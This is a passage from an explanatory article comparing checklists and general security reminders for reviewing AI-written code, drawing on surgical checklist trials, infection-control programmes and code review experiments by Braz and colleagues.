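# Checklists and security reminders for people reviewing AI-written code

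## What checklists, security reminders and code review are

Someone reviewing AI-written code before approving it can use a written list of things to check, a general instruction to look for security defects, both, or neither. AI-written code here means code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Few experiments have compared these four options on such code. Most of the evidence comes from operating theatres, medical diagnosis and the review of code that people wrote, so applying it to AI-written code is an extrapolation.

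### A list and a reminder on the same code

A checklist is a written list of specific items that a person must confirm or answer one by one. A security reminder is a general instruction to look for security defects, with no list of what to check.

Suppose a change adds a sign-up page to a website and hashes each new password with MD5. A hash is a scrambled string that a program can easily compute from a password but cannot practically turn back into it, so careful sites store hashes instead of the passwords themselves. MD5 is an old algorithm designed to be fast, which lets a thief with a copy of the database try huge numbers of guesses until one matches. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) built a code review experiment around a change of this kind, where the flaw is a single line that sets the algorithm's name to "MD5".

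A reviewer whose checklist includes "Is the password hash algorithm current?" has to find the line that hashes the password and answer the question, while a reviewer with the reminder "Look for security problems" has to think of password storage unprompted. Both need to know that MD5 is out of date, because the checklist item only shows where to look. The wording of an item also matters. OWASP's *Code Review Guide*, a free handbook from a non-profit foundation for software security, includes the item "Is password stored in an encrypted format?", and a reviewer in a hurry could pass the MD5 code because the stored password is at least not in plain text.

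The change in the experiment has another flaw. When the database reports an error, the program writes the failed query, including the user's personal details, to a log file. The item about hash algorithms doesn't help reviewers find this flaw. A longer list would include an item about logs, as OWASP's does, but it would also take more time and raise more irrelevant questions. One remedy is a tailored checklist, which keeps only the items relevant to the change under review. For the sign-up page, it might keep the questions on passwords, errors and logs and drop the ones on folder permissions. But whoever tailors the list must already have a fair idea of what could be wrong with the code. Braz and colleagues tailored theirs by hand, knowing which flaws they had planted, and imagined that software might one day do this.

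### The surgical safety checklist

People arguing about checklists often cite the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items that the operating team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The WHO (2009) manual puts one person in charge of the checklist, often the circulating nurse, who can stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with every step. WHO admits that this may irritate colleagues.

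| Pause | Who takes part | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | At least the nurse and the anaesthetist | Has the patient confirmed identity, site, procedure and consent? Is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, on the patient and working? |
| Before the first incision | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Has everyone in the room given their name and role? Has the patient had preventive antibiotics within the last 60 minutes? |
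| Before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Are the counts of instruments, sponges and needles complete? |

Items like these call for a definite action when a check fails. If the patient has not had the antibiotics, the team gives them before the surgeon cuts. If the sponge count is wrong, the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, and takes an X-ray if necessary. Counting sponges is a procedural task, meaning that the correct steps are known in advance and anyone can confirm whether they were done.

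The surgical checklist also includes open-ended questions. Before the incision, the coordinator asks the surgeon about any critical or unusual steps and asks the anaesthetist whether the patient raises any concerns. To answer, they must judge what could go wrong without a complete list of possible answers. These questions are more like reminders than tick-boxes, except that a named colleague must answer immediately, in front of the others. WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the checklist but tells them to keep the briefings and debriefings. Good results for the checklist therefore reflect the specific items and the structured conversation together, and separating their effects takes some work.

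Under WHO's design rules, each pause should have five to nine items and take no more than a minute. Every item should lead to an unambiguous action, and the list is not meant to be comprehensive. WHO also warns in its manual that the list will probably work far less well if it is used only as a written form. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality makes a similar point in *Appendix F. Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*, a self-test for hospitals that alter the list. Staff should read the items out loud, without relying on memory, so that the whole team hears them. The list is now routine in England, where *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for care, calls for it at every operation on an adult.

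### Code review and vulnerabilities

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the project accepts it. Yang, Gao and colleagues describe the usual process in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*. A developer submits a change through a tool such as GitHub. One or more colleagues read it and leave comments, the developer revises the code or replies, and once a reviewer approves, the change goes into the main body of the program. Reviewers mostly do this alone, whenever they get to it.

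Code review was once more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan set out a highly structured procedure called code inspection, in which participants met to examine the code. Most organisations have since replaced it with a lighter process that has no meeting and much less structure. Most checklist studies were done on inspections, and Braz and colleagues caution that their findings do not transfer easily to current code review. An inspection meeting is also much more like a surgical pause than a lone reviewer reading through a change is, because everyone is present and follows a set order of business.

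AI-written code blurs the roles of author and reviewer a little. The person who asked a model for the code may be the first human to read it. They are then doing a reviewer's work, even if the review tool lists them as the author.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could exploit to break its security. Unlike an ordinary bug, it can leave the program appearing to work perfectly. Users can still register and log in if the sign-up page uses MD5, so a test that only tries those two things will pass. OWASP describes secure code review as a way to verify that the right security controls are present, work as intended and are called in the right places. The first and last are hard to check by reading the code, because there is no line to notice where a control is missing.

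### Two public catalogues

People who write security checklists usually draw on existing material, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with money from the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can occur in many products, from a vulnerability, a specific instance in a specific product. Each type of weakness has a number. Braz and colleagues filed their MD5 line under CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, and the leaky log message under CWE-209. The MD5 line would also fit CWE-916, which according to MITRE's *Use of Password Hash With Insufficient Computational Effort* covers hashing schemes that fail to make password cracking infeasible or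 expensive. Because the types overlap, two competent people can give the same flaw different numbers.

Version 5.0 of the catalogue, which came out on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). No reviewer could go through that many for each change.

The OWASP Top Ten, which OWASP calls an awareness document, lists the most critical security risks to web applications. The first risk in the current edition is "Broken Access Control" (OWASP, 2025), which means that people can see or do things in a program that they have no permission for. That is fine as a heading for a training course, but it would fail WHO's test as a checklist item because it does not tell the reviewer what to do next.

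The appendix to OWASP's review guide, whose second edition dates from 2017, has the closest thing to a working checklist in either place. Its questions are grouped by topic, and each has a box for pass and a box for fail. Braz and colleagues counted 78 items, about four times as many as in the surgical list. A single reviewer goes through them alone, with no one to read them to.

### How studies measure success

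In experiments on code review, researchers usually plant flaws in code and count how many reviewers find them. The detection rate is the share of planted or known flaws that reviewers find. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that does not exist.

Suppose 100 reviewers read a change with one planted flaw and no instruction about security, and 20 of them find it. Another 100 get a reminder, and 60 find it. The detection rates are 20% and 60%, so the reminder made a find three times as likely. Many papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not:

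- without the reminder, 20 / 80 = 0.25
- with the reminder, 60 / 40 = 1.5
- odds ratio, 1.5 / 0.25 = 6

"Three times as likely" and "an odds ratio of six" describe the same result in the same 200 people. The two figures are close when the outcome is rare (with 2 finds against 6, the odds ratio is about 3.1), but the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. This difference matters because the best-known figure in this literature, the eightfold gain that Braz and colleagues report for security instructions, is an odds ratio, although they describe it in their abstract as a gain in probability.

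A detection rate can also make an instruction look better than it is when the instruction only makes reviewers more suspicious. If each of the 100 reminded reviewers also reported four harmless lines, the detection rate would still be 60%, but the code's authors would have 400 false complaints to look into.

Researchers cannot deliberately introduce errors into patients' care, so the surgical studies use other designs. A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after a change, without a comparison group that didn't get the change. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) used this design in the first large study of the surgical checklist, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. They followed 3,733 patients in eight hospitals before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, but this design cannot separate the checklist's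 effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those hospitals over the same months.

A stepped-wedge trial deals with much of that problem. Every group eventually gets the intervention, but the groups start at different times in random order, so those still waiting serve as controls for those that have started. If complications are falling everywhere for an unrelated reason, they will fall in the waiting groups too, and the researchers can allow for it.

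### Three views of what the reviewer needs

One view is that skilled people skip steps they know, so a short list of specific items will catch flaws they would otherwise miss. Another is that reviewers miss vulnerabilities mainly because they are not looking for them, so a plain reminder brings most of the benefit of a list if the team takes it seriously. A third is that the most damaging flaws depend on what a particular program is for and who might attack it, and finding them takes judgement that no list can supply.

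## The case that a checklist catches what experts forget

Supporters of short, specific checklists argue that skilled people fail partly because they don't apply what is already known. The best known supporter is Atul Gawande, the Boston surgeon who led the team behind WHO's surgical checklist. In *The Checklist Manifesto*, Gawande (2009) borrows a distinction from the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre between ignorance, when science has not yet worked out what to do, and ineptitude, when the knowledge exists but people fail to apply it. He argues that ignorance was medicine's main problem for most of history, but that scientific knowledge has grown so much in recent decades that ineptitude now matters about as much.

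### Known steps that people skip

One of his examples is a man who arrived at a San Francisco hospital with a stab wound from a Halloween party. The trauma team examined him from head to toe, tracked his pulse and breathing, and had blood ready. The wound was a neat two-inch slit, so they thought they had time. Then his blood pressure collapsed. Nobody had asked what the weapon was. Another guest had come dressed as a soldier, with a bayonet, and the blade had gone more than a foot deep, into the aorta. The patient narrowly survived.

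The surgeon who told Gawande this story was among the best trained he knew, which is partly why Gawande doubts that more training would prevent such lapses. He thinks complex work has too many steps for anyone to remember. In a *New Yorker* article that preceded the book, Gawande (2007) cites an Israeli study in which engineers watched intensive care units for 24 hours at a time. The average patient needed 178 actions a day. Staff made an error in only about 1% of them, but that was still roughly two errors per patient per day.

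The article's main example is a checklist for inserting central lines, which Peter Pronovost, a critical-care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, wrote in 2001. A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart and can cause a dangerous infection. Pronovost listed five steps that doctors had known for years: washing their hands, cleaning the skin with antiseptic, covering the whole patient with sterile drapes, wearing a sterile mask, hat, gown and gloves, and putting a sterile dressing over the site. He then asked nurses to record for a month what doctors did. In more than a third of patients, the doctors skipped at least one step.

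After that, the hospital authorised nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step. Over the next year, the share of lines that became infected within ten days fell from 11% to zero. The hospital introduced the list and the nurses' new authority together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The month of watching is better evidence for Gawande's argument, because it shows experts leaving out simple steps they had all learned.

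Pronovost saw two benefits in his lists. They helped people remember dull tasks while they were busy with urgent ones, and they spelled out the minimum that everyone should do. The second benefit goes beyond memory, because staff may never have learned why a step matters. Before he introduced a list for patients on ventilators, he surveyed the staff and found that half did not know of the strong evidence for giving these patients antacids.

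### What surgery took from aviation

Gawande traces the modern checklist to the crash of Boeing's Model 299, a new bomber, at an Army flight competition in Ohio on 30 October 1935. The plane climbed to 300 feet, stalled and fell, killing two of the five crew. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, had forgotten to release a new lock on the elevator and rudder controls. Hill was the Army Air Corps' chief of flight testing, so the Army could hardly have found a more experienced pilot. Instead, a group of test pilots wrote a checklist for take-off, flight, landing and taxiing, and pilots went on to fly the plane 1.8 million miles without an accident. This is only anecdotal evidence, because no one flew a matching set of planes without the list, and every pilot would have known about the lock after the crash.

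Aviation's more useful contribution is decades of practice in writing checklists. Gawande learned about this from Daniel Boorman, whose group at Boeing issues more than a hundred new or revised checklists a year. Boorman later helped write *Perspectives in quality* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010), the designers' account of the surgical checklist.

Boorman told Gawande that anyone writing a checklist must choose between two formats. With a READ-DO list, people carry out each step as they read it, as with a recipe. With a DO-CONFIRM list, they work from memory and experience, often separately, then stop at a set point to confirm that they have done everything they should have.

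Gawande tried a READ-DO list in a Boeing simulator when a light warned that the forward cargo door was not secure. The seven-line list included instructions to lower the cabin pressure partway, descend to 8,000 feet or the lowest safe altitude, and then release the remaining pressure. Boorman had deliberately left out radioing the control tower and finding the nearest airport, although both are critical, because experience had shown that professional pilots virtually never forget them.

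A checklist should contain only what Boorman called "killer items", steps that are dangerous to skip and that people sometimes do skip. A step that everyone remembers takes up space that another step needs. The list has to be short because, in Boorman's experience, people start taking shortcuts when a pause to go through it lasts longer than about 60 to 90 seconds.

The surgical team made its list mainly DO-CONFIRM, to leave people free to work in their own way, and dropped several items to keep it short. It cut the checks for operating-room fires, which are terrifying and preventable, because the United States has only about a hundred a year, compared with some 300,000 surgical wound infections. It kept the checks for operations on the wrong side of the body, which are also very rare, because the checks are quick and such mistakes attract a lot of attention. Gawande admits that the choices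 were neither very scientific nor consistent. Choosing was difficult partly because, as Weiser and colleagues explain, surgeons seldom record the steps they miss and medicine's simulators lagged well behind aviation's, so the designers had to rely on experts' estimates of where errors occur.

The timing of the pauses also comes from aviation. Each pause falls at a natural break in the work, while the team can still correct an omission. The designers expect mistakes and try to catch them before they do harm, an approach Weiser and colleagues call error trapping. When an expert forgets a step, usually nothing draws attention to it, but at a pause someone has to answer a question about that step.

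Pilots can also learn things they never knew from Boorman's lists. In January 2008, a British Airways plane lost power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow. Investigators suspected ice in the fuel lines and worked out that a pilot in this situation should briefly idle the engine, the opposite of what most would do by instinct. Boeing turned the advice into a checklist in about two weeks. That November, ice cut power to one engine of a Delta flight over Montana, and the crew followed the checklist and recovered the engine.

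Surgery differs from flying in ways that could make a checklist less effective. Weiser and colleagues point out that one of an airliner's two pilots has the job of monitoring the other and reporting errors, whereas an operation usually has a single dominant surgeon. Surgeons also tend to resist standard procedures, which pilots expect.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested these ideas at hospitals in Seattle, Toronto, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a rural town in Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms and enrolled every patient aged 16 or over who had non-cardiac surgery there. A trained data collector followed the patients for 30 days or until they left hospital, whichever came first. After about three months, the hospital introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and data collection started again in the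 first week of use.

Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, and the overall result stayed significant whichever hospital the researchers left out. Donald Berwick, who then ran the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, said he could not recall an innovation in care in the previous 30 years with results of this size, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third*.

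The evidence on deaths is weaker for rich countries. In the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in high-income countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. If the checklist had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time (P = 0.18). Each hospital's percentages imply a total of about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after in the high-income group, too few to show whether the checklist reduced deaths there. Complications in the high-income hospitals did fall by a statistically significant amount, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

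Haynes and colleagues propose that the checklist worked in two ways: teams carried out more of the basic safety steps, and they talked to one another more. To test the first part, the researchers recorded six steps for each patient:

- assessing the airway before the anaesthetic
- using a pulse oximeter
- having enough intravenous lines in place when they expected heavy bleeding
- giving antibiotics on time
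- confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud
- counting the sponges

The share of patients who got all six steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Spoken confirmation of identity and site rose from 54% to 92%, but the change in intravenous lines was small enough to be due to chance.

The case is strongest for antibiotics. The share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%, and wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Earlier research had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent such infections. The checklist also exposed a problem that no individual had caused. In New Delhi, Gawande reports, staff had been giving the antibiotic in the waiting area, but operations ran so late that it had often worn off by the time the surgeon cut. Once the checklist made them ask about it, they moved the dose to the operating room.

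The results for each hospital complicate this account. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries. Each cell gives the percentage of patients before and after the checklist was introduced.

| Hospital | All six steps done | Antibiotics on time | Wound infection | Any major complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 98.1 → 96.9 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 11.6 → 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 56.9 → 76.9 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
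| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 83.8 → 87.7 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 13.5 → 9.7 |
| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 80.0 → 81.8 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 7.5 → 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 96.2 | 20.5 → 3.6 | 21.4 → 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 25.4 → 50.6 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 10.1 → 9.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 42.5 → 91.7 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 12.4 → 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 18.2 → 77.6 | 4.1 → 2.4 | 6.1 → 3.6 |

Hospital 5 fits the theory well. The share of its patients who got antibiotics on time rose from less than a third to nearly all, and wound infections dropped by more than four-fifths. (Its score for completing all six steps stayed at zero because it almost never recorded an airway assessment.) When hospitals are weighted by number of patients, this one accounts for about half of the study's total fall in wound infections.

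The results at hospital 1 hardly fit the idea that the checklist worked by catching forgotten steps. Teams there were already completing all six steps for 94% of patients, so there were very few of these omissions to catch. That rate did not change, yet complications fell by about two-fifths, and this was the only high-income hospital where the fall was statistically significant on its own. At hospital 4, teams did slightly worse on the six steps and complications still fell. Across the eight hospitals, those that improved most on the steps were not the ones where complications fell most.

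Remembering these six steps therefore cannot explain the whole result, though the rest may be due to chance. Some surgeons objected that the study had not shown how the list worked. Gawande agrees in the book, and adds that better use of antibiotics could not explain why bleeding also became less common. He suspects that better communication was the main reason. None of the eight hospitals held formal team briefings before the study, and the checklist required them. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often the briefings took place, but Gawande reports that complications fell further where staff surveys showed larger gains in teamwork.

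This complicates the argument that checklists work by reminding experts of what they forget. If talking produced much of the benefit, the teams gained from something they had never done routinely, and one person reading a list alone would not get that benefit. Advocates can fairly reply that the list got the teams talking, because it set a time for the conversation and required a few questions.

Haynes and colleagues acknowledge the study's other weaknesses. They had no concurrent control group because use of the checklist would have spread from the operating rooms assigned to it to the others. To limit the influence of other trends, they kept the study under a year, and they cite US surgical data for 2007 that show no substantial change in deaths or complications. They also considered whether people improved because they knew researchers were watching. Complications fell whether or not a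 data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this, although teams without an observer still knew their hospital was trying a new safety programme.

The hospitals also got help introducing the checklist. The researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short in the first phase, sent a training video and visited in person. Local leaders gave lectures, and Gawande's team asked them to begin in the chief surgeon's operating room where possible. A hospital that got all this help without the checklist might also have improved. The study is therefore good evidence for the whole programme but much weaker evidence for the checklist alone. Later surgical trials have had mixed results.

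### Missed steps in a simulated emergency

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the checklist much better. Surgical teams usually handle emergencies from memory, whereas pilots use a checklist, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*. Alex Arriaga, Gawande and colleagues wrote checklists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions, and tested them in a realistic simulated operating room. They published the trial in 2013, and Gawande (2024) describes it in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, written for the agency that funded the trial.

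Seventeen teams from three Boston-area hospitals each faced a series of emergencies. The researchers randomly assigned each team to manage half of them with the checklists available and half from memory. Three doctors watched the recordings and marked each of 47 key steps as done or not done. An outside doctor who did not know the study's purpose rescored a random 15%.

The teams missed 23% of the steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and scenarios and for the teams' growing practice or tiredness, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

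Because the same teams worked under both conditions, in random order, neither their skill nor a trend over time can explain the difference. This makes the study the cleanest evidence that a list stops trained people from missing steps they should take. The researchers measured only whether teams missed steps, not whether patients would have lived. The scored steps came from established guidelines, so a team got no credit for noticing something the guidelines left out. The researchers also compared the list only with memory, not with a general instruction to be thorough, which is the comparison that matters most for code review.

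Few surgeons took part, and an actor or stand-in usually played the surgeon. Gawande found no sign, though, that the lists helped less when a real surgeon was present. Some teams started with the checklist but put it down mid-crisis, and others were unsure who should read it aloud or when. The researchers concluded that leaving lists in operating rooms might achieve little without training.

The same project tried a specialised version of the surgical checklist for operations that place a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. In a before-and-after comparison, teams at two hospitals went from completing 71% of the key steps to 82%. Nearly all of the gain was in steps to prevent infection. Completion of steps meant to prevent mechanical failure of the shunt did not change significantly, so listing a step was not always enough to improve how often teams completed it.

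### Carrying the argument over to code

The people in these studies were not reading code, so the argument for using checklists in code review is an analogy. It depends on security flaws recurring, on reviewers missing flaws they could have recognised, and on someone being able to list the recurring ones.

In the foreword to its review guide, OWASP describes the security flaws in web applications as "remarkably consistent across programming languages". If the same mistakes turn up in Java and in PHP, a single list can be useful in many places. Braz and colleagues note that in earlier research developers often missed even well-known vulnerabilities that are easy to detect. OWASP has already written a checklist and a chapter on each common type of flaw. Governments have published shorter versions. The Singapore Government Developer Portal's *Security Guidelines for Code Review Processes*, for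 instance, gives reviewers a summary checklist of areas that include error handling, logging and user sessions.

A list based on Boorman's principles would look different from OWASP's 78 items. Code review has an obvious pause point just before the reviewer approves the change. The list would be DO-CONFIRM, meaning that the reviewer reads the code as usual, then stops at that point to confirm a handful of things. Just as the cargo door list omits the radio, this list would omit anything that automated tests reliably catch.

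The analogy is weakest on the second claim, because a reviewer who misses a flaw may never have known about it. According to OWASP's guide, schools do not teach software developers about these weaknesses, and most developers get no training in them at work. A surgeon who forgets the antibiotic knows what it is for, but a reviewer may never have heard that MD5 is unsafe for passwords. In Gawande's terms, the profession is inept, but this reviewer is ignorant. Checklists can help here too, as the antacids and the frozen fuel lines show, if the item states the missing fact. This reviewer could use the item "Passwords are not hashed with MD5 or SHA-1" but not "Is the password hash algorithm current?" Items that specific take more upkeep, because someone has to revise them as algorithms go out of date.

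Checklist items are also harder to confirm in code review than in surgery. A nurse who reports that the sponge count is complete has usually just done the counting, but a code reviewer is checking someone else's work and may have to trace a password through several files before answering. That takes far longer than an item in a one-minute surgical pause. If a language model wrote the code, there may be no person who did the step and can vouch for it.

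For AI-written code, the argument also depends on models making the kinds of mistakes already on the lists. Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026) reports that the OWASP Top Ten team added "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software and accepting it with little checking, to the 2025 edition as an awareness item. Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, said the team had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than code people write, according to *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. The team added the item because of community feedback and professional experience. The item's advice, that developers should read and fully understand the code, is sensible but gives a reviewer nothing specific to confirm.

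## The case that attention and commitment matter more than the list

A doctor hurrying to insert a central line may remember the sterile drapes but decide to do without them this once. Gawande, however, mostly blames the limits of memory when experts skip steps they know.

Some researchers in medicine and software think inattention and lack of commitment matter more than forgetting. In their view, people often know what to look for but aren't looking, or don't care enough to act on what they know. Anything that changes what people are trying to do helps. A checklist can do that, but so can a colleague who is watching, or one sentence in the instructions for a code review. None of their evidence comes from AI-written code.

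### The Michigan infection programme

After Johns Hopkins, Pronovost took his work on central lines to Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) covers 103 intensive care units, which had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. The programme asked staff to follow five practices: wash their hands, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove lines that patients no longer needed.

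A checklist of the practices was only one part of the programme. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and they joined a conference call every other week and a statewide meeting twice a year. Staff got training and a trolley with all the supplies. Except in emergencies, someone stopped any doctor who broke the rules. Every month the team learned how many infections its patients had caught. The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, because staff couldn't follow the checklist's antiseptic item without antiseptic.

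The units counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 2.3 in the first three months after it was in place, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units reported no infections. After adjustment for hospital size and teaching status, the final rate was 0.34 times the starting rate (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50).

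This was a before-and-after study. The researchers could not assign start dates at random because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own date. Nearly half the units had no data from before the programme, mostly because they started immediately. The fall was even larger in the 53 units with complete data. More importantly for the argument about checklists, nobody observed whether staff followed the five practices, and the researchers could not tell which parts of the programme mattered.

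### How the checklist worked in Michigan

The press credited the checklist, but two of the programme's leaders, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, disagreed and wrote a reply with two sociologists. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) describes the programme as a complex effort to change culture and organisation. They wrote that a simple checklist can achieve, "on its own, not much", as Nichols reports in a University of Pennsylvania article about the paper. Both pilots and baggage handlers use checklists, they argue, and hospital care is more like handling baggage, which comes in all shapes and changes hands many times. Pronovost still said that checklists can make care safer if people use them wisely, according to Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*.

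The same four people and a fifth colleague later gave a fuller explanation in *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011). They argued that many intensive care staff had thought of these infections as a normal part of the job, and that the programme persuaded staff they were causing avoidable harm. At workshops, staff heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw that infection rates varied widely between units, which made it hard to believe that everyone was already doing their best. Each unit could compare its own rate with anonymous figures for the others, and many posted theirs on a noticeboard. If a unit failed to send in its data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.

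The checklist added to this pressure. A nurse watched each insertion, recorded whether the doctor followed the steps, and could stop the procedure. Doctors were not used to being supervised by nurses, and some rang the programme's leaders to complain that they were stirring up a revolution. Some nurses feared how doctors would react. The leaders told them to call if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some said that threatening to call worked very well.

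Dixon-Woods and colleagues therefore describe the checklist as a means of social control as well as a prompt. The doctor follows the steps partly because someone is watching and there will be a record. The programme had no standard checklist. Each unit wrote its own, as long as it kept the main principles, so careful drafting of the kind Boorman practised at Boeing probably doesn't explain the programme's success.

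But the list also made clear to nurses when to step in, which a general reminder could not do. A nurse can interrupt a doctor for not wearing a gown more easily than for lacking commitment. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the strong evidence behind the items made nurses feel safer about speaking up.

The sociologists reconstructed their explanation from documents and conversations with the programme's leaders. Nobody had studied the units from the inside while the programme was running. No group of units got the meetings, the training and the infection data without the checklist, so we don't know how well those would have worked alone.

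### The English version

Later studies with control groups suggest that the Michigan programme did work. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial in which hospitals outside Michigan that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. The results of England's attempt to copy it were less convincing.

The English programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 units, which joined in four groups at different times. In adult units, infections fell by 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days when the first group joined to 1.48 at the end. But each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining, so units waiting to join were improving just as fast. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same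 pace.

The comparison could understate the programme's effect, because the waiting units had already encountered some of its ideas. The infection counts were also imperfect. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later report on national surveillance, mentions that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one of the 17 units said the programme had transformed their care, staff in five said it had boosted work already under way, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit for what they did. Staff in only eight of the 17 units realised they were supposed to use the checklist during the insertion, and only two units consistently used it that way.

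Even so, hygiene during insertions was mostly very good. The government had been promoting the same practices since 2007, and staff in the two units outside the programme knew them too. People can evidently follow steps they know quite reliably without going through a list at the bedside, although these steps first came to them in a government list.

The programme's effect on a unit depended heavily on its senior staff. In the transformed unit, the data showed an infection rate nobody had suspected. A young consultant had nurses watch all the consultants, including himself, as well as the junior doctors, so that everyone could see the rules applied to all of them. But a junior doctor described another consultant who inserted lines wearing only gloves and would not let juniors do it any other way. A checklist would not have helped that junior doctor unless someone had been willing to challenge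 the consultant.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that England copied the parts of the Michigan programme without the community that made them work. The conference calls stopped because so few people joined, only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates, and many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. In one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". (The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape made a similar complaint to AHRQ, the US healthcare research agency, about Ontario, which he said introduced the surgical checklist without the support it needs.)

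A simpler explanation, though, is that many English units had little room to improve. They started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, and in any given month almost two-thirds of them reported no infections. English rates had also been falling under policies that staff widely considered harsh and coercive, so pressure may work even when people don't feel much commitment.

The Michigan programme also had local leaders, regular meetings and a monthly count of line infections, which made it far more than a reminder. A software team would find a similar count hard to keep, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, while a line infection usually shows up within days.

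### Developers who leave security to others

In software, the argument is about something much smaller, often a one-sentence instruction. The argument, which Braz and colleagues call the mental attitude hypothesis, is that developers introduce and miss vulnerabilities because they don't see security as their responsibility, or because they rely on colleagues, processes and technology to handle it.

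Some of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Xie and colleagues interviewed 15 developers. The developers knew about security in general but left it to security experts or to other stages of the project, and they also mentioned deadlines, budgets and customers' demands. In a survey of 184 information systems professionals, Woon and Kankanhalli found that attitude significantly affected whether people intended to develop software securely, though they may not have acted on that intention.

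Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to write code that stored passwords, according to a 2022 paper by Braz and colleagues. Half the students got instructions that did not mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other half were told to make their solution secure, and 12 of those 20 achieved at least some level of security. A similar study of freelance developers also found that asking for security had a significant positive effect.

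If the two groups of students were equally able, about 12 of the 20 who got no security instruction could have done better if asked to. This is good evidence that lack of knowledge does not explain every insecure program. However, the students may have assumed that security was not part of the exercise, and eight of those who were asked for it still failed. Writing code also differs from reviewing it. A student told to store passwords securely knows which part of the program to work on and can look up a method, but a reviewer with a general reminder has to find the weak spot first.

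### A warning and a second look

In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 reviewers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, and did not tell them at first that the study was about security. Each person reviewed a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random.

One flaw was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which the program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker can type something that changes the command. The other was that the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so users could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both come from failing to check input, and reviewers could spot either from the code in front of them.

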